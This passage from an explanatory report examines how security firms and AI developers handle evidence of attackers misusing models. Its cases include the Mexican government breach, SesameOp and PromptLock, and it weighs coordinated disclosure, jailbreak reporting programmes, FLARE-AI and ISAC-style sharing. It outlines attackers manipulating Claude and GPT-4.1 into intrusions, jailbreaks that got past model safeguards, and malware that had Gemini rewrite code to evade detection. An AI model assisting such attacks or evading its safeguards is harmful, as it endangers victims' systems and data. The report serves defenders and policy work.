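The earliest sessions were about eight weeks old when Gambit published. Under 30-day retention, the developers could have deleted them by then, unless their own systems had flagged them. Claude's refusals might have triggered a flag, but Anthropic hasn't said whether they did. Gambit may therefore have had the most complete copy of the conversations.

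At the request of the parties involved, Gambit withheld the technical report for another 45 days after its blog post, which delayed the details for other defenders.

The attacker in Gambit's case may have returned. Unit 42 discusses that case alongside later activity that it tracks as CL-CRI-1131, in which attackers again used several models. Its timeline for that group includes web certificates dated 27 February, 20 April and 19 June 2026. If the same people ran both campaigns, banning their accounts delayed them only briefly.

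### PromptLock and the checking of reports

A security firm can describe malware correctly and still misjudge where it came from, as ESET did with PromptLock. ESET found the program on VirusTotal and announced it in August 2025 as the first known AI-powered ransomware. PromptLock used a model to write scripts that searched a computer for files, copied them and encrypted them. ESET added that it had not seen PromptLock in a real attack and that the program looked like a proof of concept.

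Researchers at New York University then recognised the program as their own prototype. They had built it to study whether a model could run a ransomware attack, and uploaded it to VirusTotal while testing it. ESET updated its announcement, but by then many news outlets had reported the discovery of AI ransomware.

PromptLock used an open-weight model, so there were no account records to help correct the mistake. If it had used a hosted model, the account might have had a university email address, and the developer could have asked the account owner about the activity. But a developer that banned the account based only on ESET's announcement would have stopped a research project.

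A developer can guard against this by asking where the security firm found the program and whether anything shows that someone used it against an unwilling victim. SesameOp was running on the network of an organisation that had called for help. In the Mexican case, Gambit had records of commands and stolen data, although some of the alleged victims dispute them. PromptLock was known only from a file on a website where criminals, victims and researchers all upload files. One of its prompts also gave a Bitcoin address for the ransom that appeared to belong to Satoshi Nakamoto, the currency's inventor, which a criminal seeking payment would be unlikely to use.

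ESET's technical work was still useful because a developer could learn from it how the requests in such malware are worded, whoever wrote them. But it didn't show that a criminal had used the program.

### Where to send a report

Anthropic and OpenAI publish addresses or forms for reporting harmful use of their models, and both run separate programmes for reporting security flaws. Neither route suits misuse evidence well. The forms for harmful content are mostly for users who have seen something bad in a conversation, and the security programmes are for flaws that the company can reproduce and fix. SesameOp would have been awkward to submit through either. Microsoft presumably knew whom to contact at OpenAI, but a small security firm or a hospital's IT team may not know.

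Anthropic also gets some of its leads from "intelligence partners" it doesn't name. According to its Threat Intelligence page, its investigators follow up a lead by reviewing the activity, trying to establish who is behind it, banning the accounts and using the findings to improve safeguards. They then share what they have learned with governments, partners and the public "when relevant". The page doesn't promise a reply to the person who sent the lead or give a time limit for any of these steps.

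OpenAI's arrangements are similarly informal. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI described three groups of accounts involved in hacking. In each case, it closed the accounts and passed indicators to unnamed partners. It also reported that it and Meta had shared information that helped each other's scam investigations.

A security firm can also help a developer by publishing what it knows. One of the three groups in OpenAI's October report overlapped with hackers that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity had described publicly. Some of the code the group had worked on resembled malware that both firms had analysed. At least one of its ChatGPT accounts was registered with an email address that, according to the firms' public reports, had also sent phishing messages. Security firms investigating phishing usually have such addresses, and developers can easily look them up.

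It is unclear whether OpenAI got the address from a private message or from the firms' reports. Volexity published its analysis on 6 October, the same month as OpenAI's report, so the two companies may have been in touch beforehand.

A second group of accounts overlapped with a report by another security firm, Trellix, on attacks against South Korean diplomatic missions. This match was less conclusive because OpenAI found no evidence that its models had written the malware Trellix described and could not independently confirm that the users were North Korean. OpenAI could still close the accounts because the users were trying to develop malware with its models.

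### When the developer is also a security firm

Google and Microsoft can do much of this work internally. Google develops the Gemini models, investigates attacks through its Mandiant business and owns VirusTotal. In November 2025, Google's threat intelligence group described PROMPTFLUX, experimental malware that contained an API key and asked Gemini to rewrite the malware's code so security products would not recognise it. Google disabled the accounts and other resources connected with the malware, and no report had to pass between companies because Google had both found the malware and run the model.

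Microsoft develops its own models and hosts OpenAI's on its Azure cloud. When an attacker uses a model on Azure, Microsoft's incident responders can ask colleagues for the account records. SesameOp used OpenAI's service directly, so the responders had to ask OpenAI. They had an unusually good connection because Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and the two companies have worked together on misuse since at least February 2024. A firm unknown to OpenAI might have waited longer for an answer with the same evidence.

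To report misuse of Gemini, a security firm has to send evidence from a client's network to Google, which competes with the firm for clients. The firm may worry that the evidence will end up in Mandiant's research or Google's security products, even if Google's staff use it only to find the account responsible. Reporting to Anthropic or OpenAI raises less of this concern, although both now sell tools for security work.

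### How many investigations start with a tip

Developers' public reports give some idea of how often outside evidence leads to action. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes about 40 cases, two of which Anthropic credits to outside tips. One was the All Eyes on Wagner tip about the radio station in the Central African Republic. The other came from OpenAI and led to an account producing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics. One of the seven cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) began with a lead from Meta. It concerned an account, probably in Russia, that wrote articles for African news sites under the name of an academic who does not seem to exist.

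That makes three tips in about 47 cases. None came from a security firm, and all three concerned influence operations.

This count is a poor measure of how often security firms send useful evidence. Anthropic sets out to explain how it found the activity only for its nine influence operations, two of which started with a tip. It doesn't say what prompted any of the investigations in the six cases in its main section on hacking, where security firms would be most likely to help. Its study of attackers' techniques covers 832 accounts banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found these accounts through automated safeguards and its own team's investigations, but a tip could have started any of those investigations.

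Neither report covers the Mexican breach, although both developers banned accounts after Gambit's research. OpenAI published its report on 25 February, the day the breach was in the news, so it may have finished writing too early to include the case. Anthropic's report came out in September and covers a period that includes some or all of the attack, but Anthropic presents its cases as a selection of the most notable and novel ones.

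### Whether defenders can use the developers' reports

Security researchers have complained that the reports developers publish contain little evidence they can use. The main example is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It reported that Anthropic had detected a Chinese state-sponsored group in mid-September 2025, that the group had manipulated Claude into attacking about 30 targets worldwide, and that a few of the attacks had succeeded. Check Point Research notes that the report contained no indicators and that independent researchers disputed it for that reason. A company that feared it was among the targets had nothing to search for in its logs. Outside researchers couldn't test Anthropic's claims either, because the evidence came only from Anthropic's own monitoring.

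In *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, the research and advisory firm Forrester defends the developers. It argues that critics hold developers to the standards of the largest security vendors, although developers are not security vendors. It also argues that only the developers can see this misuse, and that an incomplete report is better than none. Forrester adds that security companies are secretive about attacks on their own systems.

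The first part of this defence explains why a developer might not publish a full analysis of an attacker's malware. It is less convincing for internet addresses, which a developer records whenever someone connects to its service. Indicators are also more valuable when only the developer can see the activity, because defenders can't get them anywhere else. Not being a security vendor wasn't a good reason for Anthropic to withhold them in November 2025, though it may have had other good reasons, such as investigations still under way at the victims.

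Anthropic's September 2026 report largely addresses the complaint. Five of the six cases in the main hacking section include indicators, such as the addresses attackers connected from, domains they controlled and places where they stored stolen data. The sixth, about Chinese-speaking hackers who used Claude to look for flaws in security products, has none. The section on a network of fake dating apps lists domains, an internet address and the technical names of two of the apps. Companies can search their logs for the domains and the address, and app stores can search for the app names.

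Some of the other lists are less practical. For a Chinese operation that compiled files on religious leaders, the listed indicators are the state's priorities, the categories of people it targeted, features of its report templates and the vocabulary of its security services. These could help another developer recognise similar prompts but would be no use to a company checking its firewall logs.

The public lists can also be out of date. Anthropic observed the dating network's internet address in April and published it in September. Attackers often change addresses within days or weeks, so a defender would mainly use an old one to check past traffic, and only if the logs still exist. Outside the public lists, Anthropic offers a fuller list of domains and accounts for one network of fake news sites, and it gave Apple and Google some details of the dating apps directly. Selected partners may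 therefore get better and earlier information than everyone else.

Indicators also can't show how much of an attack the model carried out. A defender who finds one of the listed addresses in their logs can confirm that the attacker was there, but only the developer has the attacker's sessions with the model. Check Point Research contrasts the espionage campaign with the Mexican breach, where investigators outside the developer recovered the record of what the models did. Gambit's evidence is stronger for showing the model's role, although other researchers still depend on what Gambit chooses to publish.

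### Commercial interests

Gambit published its findings on the Mexican breach as it announced $61 million in funding and came out of stealth, the period in which a startup avoids publicity. A spectacular discovery was good for the company, but that doesn't make it false. Anthropic and OpenAI had good reason to play it down, and both confirmed that they had banned accounts.

Their confirmation doesn't cover the size of the theft, where Gambit had the most to gain from a large number. Gambit reported 195 million identities and tax records, but Mexico has about 130 million people. The total may include companies, dead taxpayers and duplicates, so it is not a reliable count of the people affected.

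Larger firms have similar interests. Microsoft's article on SesameOp is both useful research and advertising. It explains in detail how the malware works, but much of its advice is to switch on features of Microsoft Defender, the company's security product. It also includes a search that Defender customers can run to find programs contacting OpenAI.

Publicity can also affect when a firm reports. A discovery is more useful for marketing if nobody else has announced it, so the firm has a reason to keep quiet until its article is ready, while the attacker's account stays open. A firm can avoid most of this conflict by reporting at once and publishing later. Neither Microsoft nor Gambit has said whether it did so.

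Developers also have a commercial interest in what they publish. Forrester defends their misuse reports but calls them marketing, because many businesses hesitate to buy AI products they don't trust. A report that begins with an outsider's discovery is less reassuring than one in which the developer detects an attacker, intervenes and adds new safeguards, since the developer's own systems had missed the attack or failed to stop it. This could be one reason so few published cases start with a tip from a security firm, though there is no direct evidence that developers leave such cases out.

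Anthropic's September report reads as more than advertising, because Anthropic admits in it that Claude helped one Chinese surveillance operation across many sessions without any safeguard intervening. But Anthropic also spends a long section accusing Chinese AI companies of covertly using Claude's answers to train their own models. Those companies are its competitors, so it has a business interest in accusing them that it doesn't have in exposing a ransomware gang. The accusations may well be right, but they are even harder for outsiders to check than a list of internet addresses.

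## Coordinated disclosure applied to misuse

Security researchers who find flaws in software also have to choose between reporting privately and publishing. Most follow coordinated disclosure, in which they privately tell the company that can fix the flaw, give it some time, and publish on an agreed date. Security firms know this practice well and could easily apply it to evidence of AI misuse. Private notice and a deadline would suit this evidence, but a long silence while everyone waits for a fix would be inappropriate.

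### How it works for software

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has taken reports of software flaws since 1988. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes the ideal case, with one reporter and one vendor (the company that makes the software):

1. The reporter finds a flaw and tells the vendor privately.
2. The vendor checks the report and quickly acknowledges it.
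3. The vendor says how and when it will fix the flaw, and the reporter agrees to publish on the same day.
4. The reporter may test the fix before its release.
5. The two sides exchange drafts of their public notices.
6. They publish on the agreed date, and users install the fix.

An embargo is the period of confidentiality between the report and publication. CERT/CC can coordinate if the vendor doesn't answer, the reporter and vendor disagree about how serious the flaw is, or several vendors are affected and only some respond.

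Two international standards cover the vendor's side of coordinated disclosure. Standard 29147, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers receiving reports and publishing notices. Standard 30111 (ISO/IEC, 2019) covers how the vendor investigates and fixes the flaw between those two steps. ISO/IEC are drafting a new edition of 30111 that will cover both handling and disclosure. Misuse cases often involve more than two parties, and FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, points out that the existing standards are mainly for vendors and two-party cases.

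The reporter usually sets the deadline. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows 45 days, while VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, at the longer end, gives vendors 120. Deadlines are getting shorter. In November 2026, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* a series of cuts to the deadlines set by Project Zero, Google's team for finding software flaws. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) did the same for flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software.

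| Organisation | Time before publication | If attackers are already using the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days, with or without a fix | Likely to be sooner |
| Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from February 2027; 30 from January 2028 | A separate Google policy applies |
| Anthropic | 90 days; from January 2027, 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others | 7 days |

Both companies give AI as the reason. If one model can find a flaw, another person's model probably can too, so an embargo now hides the flaw from fewer attackers. Silvanovich adds that attackers can now work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately. Some programmers have gone further. Jeremy Stanley was tempted to give up embargoes for any flaw found with a language model, in a message that Walton (2026) answers in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, Fox (2026) defends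 a process that depends on people and trust, however fast AI finds flaws.

### The argument for treating misuse the same way

The case for applying the same rules to misuse evidence rests on four claims:

- One party can fix the problem, so that party should hear first.
- A fix exists, or soon will.
- Silence protects users until then, because most attackers don't know about the flaw.
- Publication afterwards helps everyone.

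These claims are mostly true of a flaw in a web browser, but they are much weaker when someone is using a model to break into a company.

### Who can fix the problem

Only a browser's maker can change the browser for everyone, but stopping misuse of an AI model may require more than one company to act. In the Mexican government breach, the attacker used both Claude and GPT-4.1, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could have ended the operation alone. A cloud company or reseller may also control the account being misused.

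Coordinators have long dealt with software flaws that affect several vendors. Each vendor can fix its own product, and the fix works even if another vendor is slow. In a misuse case, however, one developer's action can make another's job harder. If Anthropic bans an attacker on Monday and OpenAI reads its report on Friday, the attacker has four days to move the work to ChatGPT. The security firm should write to all the developers at about the same time and tell each that others are involved, if its client agrees. This makes secrecy harder to keep. In its advice on cases that go wrong, CERT/CC warns that the chance of an embargo failing "grows dramatically" as more parties join.

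The victim can also act, by changing passwords or disconnecting machines, while users of flawed software often have to wait for the vendor to fix it. The victim has a say in what the firm reports, because the evidence comes from its network and it usually pays for the investigation. CERT/CC's *Ethical Considerations* lists coordinated disclosure, confidentiality and informing people as separate topics in FIRST's code of ethics, and these can conflict in a misuse case. According to FIRST (2019), responders have a duty to inform people who are at risk or can help, but must take confidentiality and privacy law into account. The firm should usually tell the victim before it tells the developer.

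### Whether a fix exists

Better safeguards also work against other attackers, which makes them closer to a software patch than to a ban on one account. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest public model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and replies. It blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so developers have to keep improving their safeguards.

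Coordinated disclosure can work without a finished fix. CERT/CC publishes after 45 days whether or not there is a patch. Project Zero will still track whether vendors have fixed the bugs it reports, but this no longer affects the publication date. Vendors and researchers often disagreed about what counted as fixed, and some vendors protect users by other means, such as switching off the faulty code.

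Without a patch, there is no obvious date for ending the embargo. It could end when the developer closes the account, when the victim removes the intruder, or when the developer improves its safeguards, and these may be months apart. A security firm that reports a misused account also has to take the developer's word that it is closed, whereas a researcher who reports a software flaw can test the patch on their own computer.

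### What silence protects

An embargo is meant to hide a flaw from attackers who haven't found it, but with misuse evidence, the attack has already begun. The 90-day embargo is for software flaws that nobody is known to be exploiting. Once there is evidence that attackers are using a flaw, CERT/CC considers the embargo "effectively moot" and wants the parties to publish whatever advice they have. Anthropic's limit in that situation is seven days. A firm that applied these software rules to misuse evidence would therefore publish it within days.

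Publishing evidence of misuse quickly could be a mistake, because the attacker may read it. Unlike a vulnerability, a misuse investigation needs to be kept secret from only one attacker, and only for a short time. Banning the attacker's account can also alert them to the investigation.

Suppose a victim's responders plan to lock the intruder out on Thursday night, when they can reset every password at once. The security firm tells the AI developer about the attacker's account on Monday. If the developer bans the account immediately, the ban may alert the attacker, who would then have three days to install another backdoor, delete logs or encrypt the victim's files. The victim would prefer the developer to save the records on Monday and close the account on Thursday.

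But then the developer would knowingly let a criminal use its model for three more days. The account may also be attacking other companies, as in the OALABS case, and an attack can succeed within hours. Waiting until Thursday could protect one company while exposing several others that had no say in the decision.

The developer can reasonably delay acting against an account for a short time if it can see that the account has only one target and the victim has a definite plan. If others are in danger, the developer should warn the first victim and act, even if the victim objects. It may be able to block the most harmful requests without closing the account. The attacker might mistake a block for an ordinary refusal, but a sudden series of refusals would look suspicious.

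Staying silent also harms people outside the investigation. Another company that the attacker has broken into can't search its logs for an internet address the attacker used unless someone has shared it.

### Who benefits from publication

When a vendor publishes a flaw, users learn that they need to install the fix. Publishing misuse evidence also helps defenders, but it can harm the victim. A SecurityWeek article argued that threat-intelligence firms should adopt responsible disclosure (much the same practice as coordinated disclosure) because early publicity can make an attack worse for its victims. This is a good reason to tell the victim first and publish carefully, but a weaker reason to wait for the developer.

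Publishing how the attacker got past a model's safeguards can also be dangerous. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) calls many AI flaws "transferable", meaning that a flaw in one system often exists in similar ones. If the firm publishes the attacker's method after one developer improves its safeguards, other developers' models may still be exposed.

The firm can disclose its findings in stages. It can send internet addresses and file hashes to likely targets early, describe the method in outline later, and name the victim only with permission. Software disclosure has precedents for sharing early. Before publication, CERT/CC may share a flaw with critical infrastructure sites that it believes are at risk. VulnCheck may give its customers details before the vendor has a patch to help them protect themselves, although this mostly helps companies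 that pay VulnCheck.

### The case for keeping the norm

A defender of coordinated disclosure could accept all of this and still want to keep the practice. It already has exceptions for live attacks and for cases with many vendors. Its main purpose is to keep reporters from publishing without warning and companies from ignoring reports. Without a deadline, a developer that does nothing faces few consequences. CERT/CC describes the embargo as a courtesy to the vendor and says that a reporter never has to wait indefinitely for a vendor that isn't making progress.

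Some evidence suggests that developers need this pressure. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reported a serious jailbreak to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and received only an automated reply. In the SesameOp and Mexican cases, the public record doesn't show how quickly the developers acted. Security firms also set embargoes case by case, as when Gambit Security held back its technical report for 45 days. Common rules would at least give everyone the same dates to record.

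Coordinated disclosure's private notice, acknowledgement and deadline can also be used in misuse cases, but the deadline puts less pressure on the developer. A researcher who finds a flaw can usually publish it when the deadline passes. A security firm may need its client's permission to publish, and the developer may know that a client that wants to keep the attack private will probably refuse.

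In July 2025, Project Zero announced a trial in which, within about a week of reporting a flaw, it would publish the names of the vendor and product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details (Willis, 2025). A security firm could similarly announce that it had reported misuse of a certain model on a certain date. This wouldn't identify the victim, and few attackers would recognise themselves if the model had many users. The firm should still wait to announce anything until its client has removed the intruder.

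### Disclosure of safeguard flaws

AI researchers already use a form of coordinated disclosure for jailbreaks, and it works badly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe Barton-Cooper's experience with SpaceXAI in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, and report that only OpenAI and Anthropic have a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for security flaws. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the large developers.

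The two companies' programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons require researchers to sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's agreement bars researchers from discussing even resolved problems outside the programme without permission. The agreements also leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. Unlike an ordinary embargo, which ends after a few months, these restrictions have no end date.

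Anthropic's newer programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much better. Researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement, can agree a publication date with Anthropic, and can tell other developers about the jailbreaks they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to pressure on Anthropic after the US government restricted access to the model.

That episode is also the best example of a dispute over severity. On 12 June, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning of the Amazon researchers' findings. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic said then that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the flaw. It later found in tests that several less capable models, including some from other companies, could do the same things. The controls ended on 30 June. Anthropic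 had an obvious interest in calling the flaw minor, but it could hardly check a flaw properly without written evidence.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to developers grading jailbreaks themselves, often against unpublished criteria. They want developers to publish those criteria and an independent body to do the grading. They support a draft scale for hacking-related jailbreaks that Anthropic had recently published after working with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Scores run from 0 to 4 and depend on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can find it.

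This scale would be a poor way to rank misuse evidence, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools scores 0 however much damage they do. LAMEHUG used its model only to generate ordinary Windows commands, so that use might well score 0, even though LAMEHUG was part of an attack on Ukrainian government bodies. A misuse report should include the number of victims and whether the attack is continuing.

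### Safe harbour for researchers

A safe harbour is a promise not to penalise someone who reports in good faith. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reporting programmes, calls it a cornerstone of disclosure in software. AI researchers have less protection, because testing whether a model will produce harmful output breaks most developers' usage rules, and a promise that covers security flaws may not cover jailbreaks.

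Longpre and Appel propose that developers publish rules for researchers and promise to take no legal action unless there is evidence that someone broke them. Their proposal summarises a longer, 34-author paper that includes wording developers can adopt.

A security firm that only reads its client's logs doesn't need a developer's promise not to act against it, because it never uses the model. The promise would help analysts who run captured malware to see what it does, since their requests look exactly like the attacker's and could get their accounts banned. It would also help researchers who test whether a stolen key still works. But a developer can make this promise only for itself, and can't waive the rights of the key's owner or of the person whose server the firm searched.

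### One report for many developers

Longpre and Appel also want a standard report form and a central Disclosure Coordination Center that would send each report to everyone affected. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, had already proposed extending software disclosure to a wider range of AI flaws.

In 2026, many of the same people built a tool for this, called FLARE-AI. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 existing reporting systems. Three accepted anonymous reports, and eight had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. The researchers found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models might have the same flaw.

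A FLARE-AI report has six required fields and up to 30 in total, and the reporter can send it to several organisations at once. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described FLARE-AI at its July launch as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations. One route goes to CERT/CC, whose experts will review the reports and, where necessary, contact the affected companies (Carnegie Mellon University, *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*).

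Parts of coordinated disclosure would work for misuse. Developers told the FLARE-AI researchers that they needed to know the model, its version, and whether someone had reached it through a website, a direct connection or another company's product such as Cursor. Security firms should include the same details in misuse reports. FLARE-AI also accepts reports of incidents that have already caused harm.

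A developer can reproduce a reported flaw, but it has to match misuse evidence to its own records. A form for reporting flaws would therefore also need fields for keys, account names and exact times if it were used for misuse. A firm could use one form for both and send a jailbreak to a dozen developers, since that may protect all their models. Sending a stolen key or a victim's files that widely would spread the damage, so the accounts and the victim's data should go only to the companies that need them.

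### The coordinator for dual-use capabilities

In a related proposal, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) suggested that the US government appoint a coordinator for reports of dangerous new model abilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. "Dual-use" means that such abilities can also help defenders. Developers and outside researchers would send evidence to the coordinator, which would pass the important reports to "defenders", mainly government agencies but also companies that could act. In one hypothetical example, a model shows a new hacking ability before its release, and the government and the developer use it to protect critical infrastructure before criminals have anything similar.

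The plan called on Congress to choose the coordinator and strengthen reporting requirements. A 2023 executive order already required some developers to report to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the European Union had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI. The closest US development came in June 2026, when another executive order provided for a government clearing house, but only for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic promised to take part and to notify the government when it identifies significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse.

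For misuse evidence, the most useful part of the 2024 plan is that it sends reports to people who can protect potential victims, as well as to the developer. Its timing is less helpful, because a coordinator that hears about a new ability before release may have months to prepare, while an attack in progress leaves hours or days. Companies may also report less to a coordinator that can punish them. Wei and Heim examined reporting in nine safety-critical industries and concluded that one system can rarely serve both learning and accountability, because fear of fines discourages voluntary reports.

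### When one of two developers does not answer

Suppose a security firm finds an attacker's chat logs on a client's server. The attacker used developer A's model to break in and developer B's to sort the stolen files. The intrusion began 20 days ago and is still going on. With the client's permission, the firm writes to both developers on the same day. Developer A finds the attacker's account within hours. Developer B sends only an automated reply.

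When an attacker uses models from two developers, A and B, and A closes the attacker's account, the attacker may do everything with B's model. But if A waits for B to act, the attacker keeps access to both. A should save its records immediately and close the account when the security firm's client is ready to lock the attacker out, or sooner if other companies are in danger.

Meanwhile, the firm should try to reach B through other channels, such as its address for reporting security flaws, the cloud company that hosts its model, or the national cyber incident response team. Developer A may also have a contact at B, since developers have passed leads to each other before. The firm should tell A exactly what it may forward, because the client may not want its name shared with a second developer.

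Anthropic's new policy for software flaws is to seek an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply. That would be too slow here, because if B keeps text for 30 days, it will have deleted the text from the first five days of the intrusion by then. The firm should ask for help after a day or two. CERT/CC takes on software cases in which only some vendors respond, and it may have a contact at B. But it can decline any case, and this one doesn't involve a software vulnerability.

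Once the attacker is out, the firm can publish the indicators if the client agrees. Whether to name B is harder to decide. Naming a silent software vendor lets its customers protect themselves, but B's customers are in no particular danger from this attacker. Naming B could also show criminals which developer ignores reports. That risk seems small, because criminals can already see whether B closes their accounts. B also has little reason to improve if nobody knows about its silence. The firm should send B a draft, as CERT/CC recommends for unresponsive vendors, and allow it a few more days. If B still doesn't answer, the firm should name it and give the dates of its messages to B, but leave out how the attacker got B's model to help.

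If B replies on day 45, it can still find and close the account. But unless B's own systems flagged the sessions, their text will be gone, and B won't be able to tell the client which stolen files the attacker gave the model.

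## Information sharing and analysis centres and the proposed AI-ISAC

A developer that receives a report can close the attacker's account, but it rarely knows whom the attacker will target next. Companies in the same industry tend to face the same attackers, and many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) through which members warn each other. Members report what they have seen. The centre's staff check the reports, remove the reporting member's name and send the information to the other members.

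The US government began encouraging industries to set up ISACs in 1998, because private companies own most of the country's banks, power grids and telephone networks. Most ISACs are non-profits that serve a single industry. This structure suits AI developers poorly because attackers use their models against every industry.

### How the financial industry's centre works

FS-ISAC, founded in 1999, serves banks and other financial companies. Its *Operating Rules* limit full membership to regulated financial firms and their trade associations. They pay annual fees, and their membership tier determines which services they get. Small US banks and credit unions can sign up for critical warnings only. Regulators can't normally use the centre's channels, which probably makes banks more willing to report their own security failures.

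Reporting is voluntary. A member can fill in a form in SHARE, the centre's alert system, or write to its analysts. The report should concern something that happened to the member, another financial firm or a company they depend on. A news article doesn't count as a submission unless the member can connect it to an event on its own systems.

A report submitted through SHARE then goes through several steps:

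1. Software confirms who sent the report and extracts the indicators, such as internet addresses and file hashes.
2. It compares them with earlier reports and outside databases, and gives each one a confidence score.
3. It publishes an automated alert without the reporter's name, unless the reporter has agreed to let FS-ISAC include it.
4. An analyst may then write a fuller alert that explains the attack and connects it with others.

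FS-ISAC sends out its automated alerts without human analysis. Its *FAQs* explain that the aim is speed, and a label on each alert warns readers that no one has analysed it. A bank can reasonably block an internet address because of such an alert, since it can easily remove the block if the alert is wrong.

FS-ISAC treats a report as amber if the reporter doesn't choose a Traffic Light Protocol label. Members may share an amber report with colleagues who need it. They may also share it with a service provider that is contractually bound to keep it confidential, if this helps protect their own organisation. FS-ISAC passes information to government agencies only with the reporter's permission.

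Some centres also look for threats themselves. In testimony to a US House subcommittee, Visner (2026) described a watch centre that Space ISAC has run in Colorado since 2023. It monitors threats to space systems using public sources and data from members and partners.

### STIX and TAXII

A large bank receives too many alerts for its staff to copy every address into a firewall by hand, so FS-ISAC also publishes indicators in a form that security software can read. STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a standard format for describing threats, and TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) is a standard for sending those descriptions between computers.

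A STIX file consists of objects. An "indicator" object contains a pattern to search for, such as an address or a file hash, and the date from which the pattern applies. A "malware" object describes a malicious program, and a "relationship" object can record that the indicator points to that program. The sender can add a Traffic Light label and a confidence score from 0 to 100. A recipient that finds the same indicator on its own network can send back a "sighting" object.

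A TAXII server holds collections of these objects. A member's software logs in, downloads everything added since it last connected, and loads the new indicators into the member's security tools without anyone having to read them first.

STIX 2.1, the format FS-ISAC uses, has no standard object for a prompt or an AI model. One sender can list the model as a "tool" and put the prompt in a note, but another may record them differently, and software can't reliably match the two records. An API key could go in the field for a password found inside malware. STIX allows extensions, so security firms and developers could agree on a common way to record such details.

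### A bank's report, step by step

Suppose a bank finds malware on an employee's computer. Like LAMEHUG, the malware sends a fixed prompt to a hosted model and runs the commands the model returns. The bank recovers the program, the prompt, an API key, the time of each request, and the address of the server that received the stolen documents.

The bank reports the program and the server to FS-ISAC, whose software sends out the program's file hash and the server's address. A second bank's systems load them automatically and find that one of its computers has contacted the server. Without the alert, the second bank might have taken weeks to discover this.

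The developer of the model has heard nothing. It isn't a financial firm, so it can't be a full member. It might qualify as a vendor if it sells security tools to banks, but vendors can't read the alerts in SHARE, join the members' chat or receive the automated feed. The evidence can still reach the developer in other ways:

- The first bank can send it directly, because the sharing rules don't stop a member from passing on its own information.
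- The second bank can forward the amber alert if the developer is one of its service providers, has a contractual duty of confidentiality, and can help protect the bank. A bank that doesn't use the developer's products probably can't.
- FS-ISAC's staff could contact the developer with the first bank's permission. The rules describe arrangements of this kind with government agencies and national response teams, but not with AI developers.

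A direct report is the best of these, because removing the source's identity can also remove information the developer needs for matching. An anonymous alert has to leave out the bank's own internet address, and a developer that received the alert second-hand wouldn't know whom to ask for the address.

The bank should keep the API key out of its report to FS-ISAC, because an automated alert could deliver a working key to people at many other companies before anyone noticed. The bank can tell the other members that it found a key and sent it to the developer.

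### The planned AI-ISAC

In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed an ISAC for AI. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would lead it, with help from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre would share "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across the 16 sectors, such as energy and finance, that the US government classes as critical infrastructure.

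The plan does not make clear whether an "AI-security threat" is an attack on an AI system, an attack that uses one, or both. Misuse evidence concerns attacks that use AI. Cybersecurity Dive expected the centre to cover both kinds of threat, including autonomous malware and vulnerabilities in models.

Just over six months after the plan came out, the centre was still a proposal. On 3 February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, told reporters that a "pre-decisional memo" with several options was going through the government. He knew of no timeline, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. The government wanted to avoid duplicating companies' existing arrangements, such as the sharing agreement run by the Frontier Model Forum. CyberScoop's *What’s next for DHS’s forthcoming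 replacement critical infrastructure protection panel* adds that Andersen did not want a government body working separately from the industry's own efforts.

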